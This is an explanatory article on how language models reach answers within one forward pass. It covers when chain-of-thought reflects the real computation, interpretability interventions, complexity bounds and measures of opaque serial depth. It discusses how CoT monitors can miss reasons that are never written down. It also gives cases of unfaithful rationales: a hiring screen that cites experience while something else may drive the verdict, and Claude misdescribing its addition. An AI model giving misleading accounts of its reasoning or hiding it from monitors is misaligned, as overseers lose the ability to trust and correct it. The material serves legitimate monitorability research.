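# Single-Pass Decisions and Post-Hoc Rationalisation in Language Models

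## How a language model reaches an answer, with and without written reasoning

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It can answer a question at once or write out some reasoning first. That reasoning looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, and developers partly rely on it as one when they read it, or have other programs read it, to catch mistakes and misconduct. How far they can rely on it depends on where the answer came from. A single-pass decision is one that a model can reach by running the input through its layers once, without needing any written intermediate step. A post-hoc rationalisation is text that the model writes after the answer is settled, giving reasons for the answer but leaving out or misstating what actually settled it.

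Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications. The prompt contains the job advertisement, an applicant's CV and a yes-or-no question about whether to interview the applicant. The employer first has the model reply with a single word, and it replies "No". The employer then runs the same application again and lets the model explain itself before it answers. This time the model writes a sensible-sounding paragraph saying that the applicant has good qualifications but only two years of experience where the advertisement requires five, so an interview would be premature. It then answers "No" again.

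### One forward pass

Before the model can process the application, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The application might produce 800 of these lists, which pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer revises the list at every position, and researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets each position draw on information from earlier positions. The feed-forward network handles each position separately and, as *The Decoder-Only Transformer* explains, in the same way whatever the other positions contain. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and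 the software picks a token. The run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass.

For a one-word reply, the model computes its answer at the last position in the prompt, just after "yes or no?". By the top layer, attention has brought in information from the CV and the advertisement, and the model might give "No" a probability of 0.8. The layers below may well have compared two years with five, but any such comparison exists only in the activations, so a reader can't see it in the output.

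In a forward pass, the network works on all 800 positions at the same time, so it can weigh language skills in one place and employment dates in another. It has much less room for a long series of steps that each depend on the previous result, because each step has to happen higher in the stack of layers than the last. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit using circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. Circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each has to wait for an earlier one. For a standard transformer, the paper's bound on that chain grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the text's length. A CV twice as long therefore gives the model more to work on in parallel but hardly any more consecutive steps.

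The limit also appears in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) found that, in three fairly small models, accuracy without written reasoning fell as problems needed more consecutive steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level.

### Feeding the text back in

One forward pass yields one token. To get a sentence, the software appends that token to the text, runs the model on the longer text, appends the next token, and so on. Chain of thought, or CoT, is reasoning text that a model writes in this way before its final answer. It requires no separate reasoning module. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a request to explain the answer is enough to make a response open with "Let's break down the problem step by step", and next-word prediction then produces the steps as it would any other text. Researchers had earlier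 trained models to write their steps on a "scratchpad". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses the same image to describe how a model writes down an intermediate result and then processes it as input.

Writing before answering allows a model to carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. If a model with 60 layers answers immediately, no chain can run through more than 60 layers. If it writes a 100-token paragraph first, each token becomes input to the next pass, so a chain can run through about 6,000 layers. In the screening example, the model could write "only two years of experience" early in the paragraph. A later pass would then have that phrase in its input from the first layer, and could use all 60 layers to judge whether two years is enough. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes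 CoT as a form of working memory. It notes that in a standard transformer, CoT is the only way for information to flow from later layers back to earlier ones.

Most of what a language model computes in a single pass never gets into the text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers.

Much of a language model's earlier computation stays available when it produces a new token. The software stores part of the results from every earlier position in a key-value cache, and the attention in each new pass reads from that cache. Information therefore reaches a later token both through the written text, which a person can follow, and through the activations at earlier positions, which the text does not show. Through these activations, a layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier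 positions. Layer 30 at a new position can use what earlier positions had worked out by layer 29, but not what they worked out at layer 50. A finished result can still reach higher layers at later positions, but it can go through the full stack of layers again only if the model writes it down.

In the rejected applicant's case, the upper layers may already hold something that amounts to "reject" by the end of the prompt. Every later pass could use it, so it could shape the polite opening about qualifications, the "but" that follows, and the choice of experience as the objection. The final "No" could also draw on it directly and take nothing from the paragraph. It is just as possible that the prompt left the matter open and that writing the words "only two years" led the model to reject. In either case, each word came from a forward pass with its own unseen computation. A CoT is therefore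 a series of single passes connected by text, and reading that text doesn't show the computation inside each pass.

Some newer designs add another route for information to pass from one step to the next. The model in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the top layer's activations from the previous step back into the input together with the chosen token, and the model in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) has a similar loop. Long chains of computation could then run from token to token without passing through the text. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) expect that such designs could greatly lengthen unseen reasoning.

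Outsiders cannot easily tell how close any commercial model comes to this. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also makes less of its thinking visible. In a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dismissed the coverage as "confused reporting". Sheffield and colleagues report that he also said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra can do somewhat more unseen work per token than older models, but it lacks the open-ended loop of a full-bandwidth design.

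### Reasoning models and the meaning of "single pass"

At first, people obtained CoT by prompting a model to write out its steps. A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developer has trained it to produce a long CoT before it answers. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that its models learn through this training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The training method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that the reward usually depends on the final answer and that nobody grades the CoT directly. While an ordinary model's explanation is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes, a reasoning model's CoT mainly has to help it get the answer right. That is a reason to expect the CoT to contain more of the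 reasoning that leads to the answer, at least on questions where reasoning helps.

An answer without CoT can still take more than one forward pass, because each pass produces only one token. A model can answer "No" in a single pass, while "No, but keep the CV on file" takes several, and each later word can build on the earlier ones. Few interesting questions have one-token answers, so researchers usually use the looser test of whether the model can answer with no reasoning text before the answer. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, treats "no CoT" and "single forward pass" as equivalent. The difference matters little for short answers, since a few extra answer tokens leave hardly any room to reason.

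A bigger problem is that models often write out reasoning even when asked not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) reasoning problems and asked for the final answer alone. On two mathematics benchmarks, the reply ran past 16 tokens 43% of the time. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long replies about a third of the time. Some long replies only restated the question, but roughly two thirds of those on the mathematics problems contained a step towards the answer, compared with at most 1% of the short replies.

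Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced the answer. They wrote its opening into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. For the job application, this would mean starting the reply with "Decision:" and allowing one more word. The choice of method can greatly change the measured gain from CoT. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, seemed to gain only 2.7 percentage points over requested answers, but it gained 16.0 over forced answers. Of 20 published comparisons the team examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer, so older claims that a model "did not need" CoT deserve some suspicion.

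Forcing can change how a model answers because it inserts words the model did not choose. It is also becoming harder to avoid, as the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. By contrast, so-called decision models score a fixed list of options in one pass and return no text. If the employer used one of those, the strict sense would apply by design.

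### Checking the reasons against the decision

A CoT is faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer. The screening paragraph gives lack of experience as the reason for the rejection. If that caused the rejection, so that the same applicant with five years of experience would have got a "Yes", the paragraph is faithful. If the applicant's name caused it, as has happened in hiring experiments, the paragraph is unfaithful, even though every statement in it about the CV is true. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the decision was good, since a model might reject someone for a silly reason and report that reason accurately.

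Much of the practical interest in faithfulness comes from monitoring. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's CoT or its actions to detect unwanted behaviour. OpenAI monitors internal use of Astra, including its CoT, with a system that alerts staff who can stop the work. A monitor at the employer's office would catch a paragraph that gave the applicant's age as a drawback, but not one that mentioned only experience, whatever had driven the verdict. The one-word reply would contain no reasoning for the monitor to read.

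Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses probing to study how far ahead models plan their reasoning. To study verdicts, researchers could run the model on thousands of applications, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and train the probe to predict which verdict the model will eventually write. If the probe predicts well on new applications, the activations contained information about the verdict before the model wrote the first word of its paragraph. This doesn't show that the model had already decided, because weak CVs tend to lead to rejections and the probe may only have learned to recognise a weak CV.

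Steering goes further by changing the model's activations. Researchers pick a direction, for instance the average difference between the activations for applications the model accepts and those for applications it rejects, and add it while the model runs. If this turns "No" into "Yes", that direction can influence the verdict. The model's explanation might also change, now calling two years of experience ample. That would look like reasons made to fit a verdict, but the added direction could also have changed how the model weighed experience, which then led to the new verdict in the ordinary way.

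The model gave the one-word "No" without writing any reasons, so written reasoning could not have influenced it. It gave the other "No" after writing a paragraph that any later pass could use as input, but the prompt may already have determined the answer. The paragraph may therefore have produced the decision or only accompanied it.

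## What would count as reasoning inside a forward pass

The model answered only "No". It may have compared the applicant's two years of experience with the required five without writing the comparison down, or it may have done something cruder, such as react to a short CV.

A testable definition of internal reasoning has three parts. The model's activations represent an intermediate result, such as "too little experience". Later layers use that result to compute the answer. If researchers change the result inside the model, the answer changes accordingly. For example, replacing "too little experience" with "enough experience" partway through the layers should turn the "No" into a "Yes". If the answer stays the same, the model probably decided on some other basis, even if a probe can read the applicant's experience from the activations.

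The definition applies to single answers. A model can work out one answer and simply recall the next from its training.

### Questions that need two facts

Researchers often study internal reasoning with two-hop questions, which need two facts, one after the other. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), the answer is r₁(r₀(e)), where e is the song, the function r₀ maps a song to its performer, and the function r₁ maps a person to their spouse. If a model answers by internal reasoning, it should represent Lennon somewhere in its layers and use that representation to find Ono.

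It could also get the answer right without doing so. Its training text may have contained a phrase like "the singer of Imagine and his wife, Yoko Ono", and it may have stored the whole answer. Or it may take a shallow shortcut, since the song's title and Ono's name occur together in many texts and that association alone could make her name the most likely reply. Such a model might also say "Yoko Ono" if the question asked for the performer's sister. *Layer-Order Inversion* raises another possibility, that a model encodes "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and goes straight from songs to spouses.

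Correct answers alone are therefore weak evidence of reasoning. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, defines implicit reasoning as solving multi-hop tasks in a single forward pass without chain of thought. How much a test based on that definition shows depends on how well it rules out stored answers and shortcuts. Yao and colleagues had strong safeguards against both because they trained small models from scratch on data they controlled. Most tests of commercial models lack those safeguards because outsiders don't know what the training text contained.

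One partial remedy is to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly by associating an American actress with the United States, without representing the intermediate answer, 1984. The team excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. A model can therefore have a high average score on two-hop questions and still rarely combine the facts in some categories.

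### From Dallas to Austin

Looking inside the model gives more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin".

Because individual neurons were hard to interpret, the team trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made up of 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The team traced which features drove which others for this one sentence and drew the result as an attribution graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut alongside this two-step route that did not depend on Texas.

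The substitute only approximates Claude, so the graph was a hypothesis, and the team tested it by intervening in Claude itself. They sorted related features into groups, then held one group at a time at a negative multiple of its normal activation and let the model complete the sentence. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. They had fixed the groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

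For the decisive test, the team ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features that had replaced the Texas ones. They then ran the Dallas sentence again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as would someone who thought Dallas was in California. If the model had merely stored "Austin" as the ending of this sentence, changing the state should not have produced California's capital.

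The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much that step normally contributes compared with the shortcut, since a strong enough push could override other influences. Some swaps did need a stronger push, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. In the lower layers, the team's method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues relied mostly on changes in the model's answer. Their tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes, so the Dallas case establishes that internal reasoning happens but not how often.

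The same study contains an example closer to a real judgement. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and the model had to pick one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active in the model. When the team suppressed them, the model's most likely reply became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders the model had also represented as possible diagnoses. So the unwritten diagnosis of preeclampsia had influenced which symptom the model chose.

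Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes swaps with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the researchers exchange two concepts: they measure how strongly each pattern is present, switch the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant".

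Replacing "France" with "China" also changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency. The same edit would not have changed all four answers if they were stored separately, so different later computations must have used the same representation of the country.

Another swap shows why it matters whether later layers use a representation. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The edit had no visible effect on the continuation, although both tasks depend on the language of the text. When the researchers removed the strongest of these patterns throughout, Claude still wrote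 fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

### Facts the model learned separately

Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many training documents, so a model may have stored the answer. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They generated 693 chains about fictional characters. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct, by continuing their training on these facts. The two facts in a chain never appeared in the same document, and each was worded in 30 different ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without CoT, so that the models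 could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly. On the test chains, they did well when they could first write that Russ's spouse is Hay, but no better than chance when they had to name the city at once. The two models that allowed a finer measurement gave the right city about as much probability as a random city from the other answers, with no sign of even a faint tendency towards the right one.

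The model may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the pass identifies Hay only after the layer that could have supplied the birthplace. But if facts landed in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone would leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into Llama's lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above, and the model still failed. They also rewarded Llama for representing the bridge at an intermediate layer, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

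Llama did answer some two-hop questions without CoT when both facts had appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The shared-document result is ambiguous, because text that mentions both Russ and Showing can teach a direct link between them. The prompt result is harder to dismiss, because the model had never seen these characters before.

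The best evidence came from a mixture of invented and real facts. For example, Llama learned through fine-tuning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the fine-tuned models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT, about a third of the 65% they could have reached by combining the facts perfectly. No text could have linked Nadia to Odersky. Because the researchers chose her favourite language, the experiment is also a kind of intervention on the bridge, made through training instead of through the activations.

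Balesni and colleagues conclude that both kinds of earlier result should be interpreted cautiously. Models may succeed on real-world questions because they stored the answers or saw the facts together in training, and they may fail on invented facts because of the artificial way they learned them. The team could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but they suspect that a model represents Hay differently as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. Writing "Hay" in a CoT would avoid this problem because the model would then receive the name as ordinary input.

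### Two-hop and three-hop results from 2026

An experiment with new model designs fits that suspicion. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose bridge appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them, and neither did an ordinary looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop in the form a written token would have when entering the network. Two of three versions became almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When such models were trained to predict every token, as real language models are, their accuracy rose for a while and then declined. The form in which the bridge arrives therefore seems to be only part of the problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not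 Enough* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge but their higher layers often failed to use it.

Training can easily produce something that only resembles reasoning, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the text also stated combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The rest appeared only in plain biographies. In the basic comparison, the models recalled 97% of single facts about the second group but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions about them. With the most effective mix of training text, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for the first group and stayed at 1% for the second. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% for both groups. Karmim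 and colleagues infer that the models had formed associations about particular people and had not learned a reusable way of combining facts, although a two-hop test limited to the first group would have suggested that they had.

Those models are tiny by current standards, but increasing size alone improves results slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-hop questions about birth years in models trained from scratch on general text. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and their advantage over guessing mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added to the question. Yao and colleagues found that the amount of training data their small models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

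Large open models do better, especially when the prompt contains the facts they need. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models with reasoning switched off on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It counted a chain only if the model could answer each of its links separately. From memory, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop ones. When the prompt supplied the facts, with invented names for every entity and 16 decoy chains mixed in, the three models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. The invented names rule out stored answers, and the decoys make it hard to guess the answer without following the chain. Among closed models, GPT-6 Astra can answer some chains of four or five facts from memory without writing anything first.

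The screening prompt resembles the easier condition, since the required five years and the applicant's two are both in the text. But a problem can still be hard when the prompt contains all the facts. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections of a random network in the prompt and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given start. The models that could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time found such a point only 9–40% of the time. One likely reason is that the network branches, so a model has to keep track of several neighbours at once and rule out points that are also directly connected to the start.

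### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In all these cases, a person would also take the expected intermediate step. Models can also compute an answer in ways nobody taught them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 at once and correctly. Lindsey and colleagues used the same tracing method to see how, and found two pathways that work in parallel.

One pathway estimates the sum. Some of its features respond when a number near 36 is added to one near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two pathways give the right answer without any step that corresponds to carrying a digit.

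Part of the process is recall, because the model has memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. It then uses that fact as a step towards a sum it need not have memorised. The same step also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

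The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation as well and found the same features active as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation doesn't match the computation because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums internally without any such guide.

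Claude did compute the sum, then, but described its method incorrectly. Checking the description would not have revealed the error, because every step in it is correct arithmetic and leads to 95. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence for or against internal reasoning, since it may include steps the model never took or, as with Claude here, leave out a working method. The example concerns one older model and one kind of sum, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their reasoning.

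### Is "reasoning" the right word?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to calling the process reasoning. In ordinary use, reasoning means going through explicit steps. *Verbalizable Representations* describes deliberate human reasoning as an effortful process in which one thought leads to the next. Someone reasoning this way can stop, notice a mistake, go back and tell others how they reached their conclusion. A forward pass does none of that. Recognising a face also involves intermediate stages in the brain, and few people would call it reasoning. On this view, Claude's route from Dallas to Austin is fast processing with an intermediate stage, which isn't enough to make it reasoning.

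The objection has some force, because the causal definition is permissive enough to include a pocket calculator doing long addition. Meeting it doesn't imply understanding or awareness. But the dispute over CoT is about whether a model can do a necessary step without writing it down, and calling the unwritten steps "processing" doesn't change that question. A definition that requires explicit steps would also misclassify the screening replies. It would count a written paragraph as reasoning even if the paragraph had no effect on the verdict, and it would exclude an unwritten comparison that determined the verdict.

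Explicit thought and mere processing may also be less distinct than the sceptic supposes. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude could, when asked, name some of its internal concepts and keep a concept active internally while copying out an unrelated sentence. People associate these abilities with deliberate thinking, and Claude showed them without writing out any steps.

A harder problem for the causal definition is that a failed intervention is difficult to interpret. If swapping an intermediate result leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that result, or the researchers may have edited the wrong features. Two-hop trivia is also a narrow sample of the reasoning people want to understand. Balesni and colleagues call it a convenient stand-in for multi-step reasoning and note that it differs from the cases that worry safety researchers, such as a model working out how its evaluators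 will test it. In those cases, most of the relevant facts might already be in the prompt, and models combine facts from the prompt far more reliably than facts from memory.

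## How much reasoning fits into one forward pass

A two-hop question needs two consecutive steps, and a model with dozens of layers has room for more. A prompt might list 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box, and ask the model to start at box 17, follow the slips 100 times and name the last box. The steps have to be done in order because each slip determines which box to open next.

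The obvious method takes one layer per lookup. Attention in the first layer fetches the number in box 17, and attention in the second layer uses that number to fetch the next one, so a model with 60 layers runs out of layers with 40 boxes left. With CoT, the model could write down each box number as it went, and no single pass would need more than one lookup.

A better method can follow a much longer chain in the same 60 layers. A forward pass processes all positions at once, so in one round the model could work out where two steps lead from every box in the list. In the next round it could combine pairs of these results to get four steps from every box, then eight, reaching 2ʳ steps after r rounds. Seven rounds are enough for a chain of 100. Attention in a language model only reaches backwards, so the position of one box can't use information from a box listed later, but repeating the list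 in the prompt once per round would solve this. The number of layers limits how many computations the model can do in sequence, but a problem may need fewer sequential computations than it seems to.

### What Merrill and Sabharwal proved

Even the shortcut method needs more rounds as the chain grows, while the number of layers stays the same. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for an input of n tokens, the model stores its internal numbers to about log n bits of precision.

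TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can add, multiply, sort and count. Complexity theorists conjecture that they can't follow an arbitrarily long trail from box to box, or track five cups through any number of swaps. If the conjecture is right, any fixed transformer that must answer in one forward pass will fail on these problems when the input is long enough.

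In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate tokens it writes. If that number grows only with log n, where n is the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, and the layers normalise their inputs in a slightly unusual way, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and switches between a fixed set of states. This is enough to solve the cups problem. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including the boxes problem.

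These positive results assume an idealised form of attention, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them.

The negative result is also weaker in practice, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas real prompts have a maximum length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer whose layers increase in proportion to log n can handle the cups and tell whether two points in a network are connected. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so a model with 60 layers might have room for a complete shortcut method for any list of boxes that fits into its prompt. Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in an uncertain environment, which is too serial even for circuits whose depth grows with log n, if widely held conjectures are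 true. The theorems explain why writing helps with long serial problems, but don't give the number of steps at which a particular model has to start writing.

### Counting the steps in real models

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah published opaque serial depth, a measure based on circuit depth that can be calculated for particular model designs. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as chain of thought.

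Opaque serial depth is defined by treating the model as a circuit of simple operations. Adding two numbers, multiplying them, taking the larger of the two, or applying a simple function to a single number each counts as one step. A person can read some points in the circuit, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. Every readable point u is a function f_u of other readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(f_u), where Depth(f) is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes f. The definition excludes circuits vastly larger than the network, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

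Finding the shallowest circuit is hopeless in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead take the circuit that the network already is and count its steps, which gives an upper bound. They demonstrate the count on a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and turns negative results into zero, which takes 2 steps.
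- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and removes negatives (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but leaves negatives alone, which makes 3.

The toy network's depth is therefore at most 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same procedure gives a bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂T for a text of T tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662, and halving the text would lower it by only 20. The steps that depth counts are very small. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 of them, so a depth of 11,662 amounts to far fewer steps of what a person would call reasoning.

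For some newer designs, the result depends mostly on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, has nearly the same layers as Gemma 4 26B, but it fills a canvas with random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times instead of writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it considers likely there. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B at a length of 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, the bound is 608,016 if nobody can read the blended vectors, because a computation could then run through all 48 revisions unseen. If people can read them, it is 23,571, only slightly more than Gemma's. DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so even if the vectors are unreadable, its usual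 depth may be only about a third of 608,016.

The team tested the assumption by reducing each vector to its few most likely tokens. When they kept the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science problems. The informative tokens were usually guesses at nearby words in the final text. These results favour the lower figure for this model, though Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make such vectors much harder to read.

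Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could use to work out a model's depth before training it, without running experiments. Under their definition, published in November 2026, a point in the circuit is readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, still produces only tokens whose meaning comes from pretraining, and has not been modified to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. A blend of several tokens does not qualify, even if people could make sense of it. A model whose CoT has become gibberish through reinforcement learning still meets the definition, which doesn't depend on how legible the text turns out to be. Across open-weight models, the resulting depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

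An upper bound of this kind follows from the model's design, so a network with random weights gets the same figure as a fully trained one. The circuit that researchers count may also be deeper than necessary, because a shallower one could do the same computation. In the calculations by Engels and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B has a bound of 13,750, well below the 21,235 of the smaller 26B model. The smaller model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had concluded that this design probably reduces depth, so the method may be inflating its figure. The bound can rule out a computation that needs a million consecutive steps, but only testing can show what a model can do below that limit.

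### Measuring the ability in human minutes

Researchers test how much reasoning fits into one forward pass by giving models problems and allowing no written working. They usually summarise the results as a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without CoT. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, covered a much wider range of tasks and included models going back to 2019. It estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes.

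The minutes are estimates of how long a suitable person would need for each problem, and for competition mathematics that person is a strong student. Since such estimates can be well off, the *Think Fast* team builds uncertainty about them into its calculation. It also corrects scores for guessing, so that 25% on a test with four options counts as zero. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t. With h for the horizon and s for the steepness, the curve is

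p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If s is small, the chance of success falls so slowly as difficulty rises that h is hard to locate. This was a minor problem for GPT-5.5 and a serious one for the next model.

According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, doubling about once a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026), and the forecast was out of date within days.

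The team ran Astra on 37 of its benchmarks, 31 of which require a one-token answer. A system prompt told the model to answer from "immediate recall" with its very first token, and the software counted zero hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37. Scores rose from 64% to 89% on graduate-level science questions and from 28% to 92% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Earlier models had received a different prompt, which could explain part of the improvement, though the team doubts that this matters.

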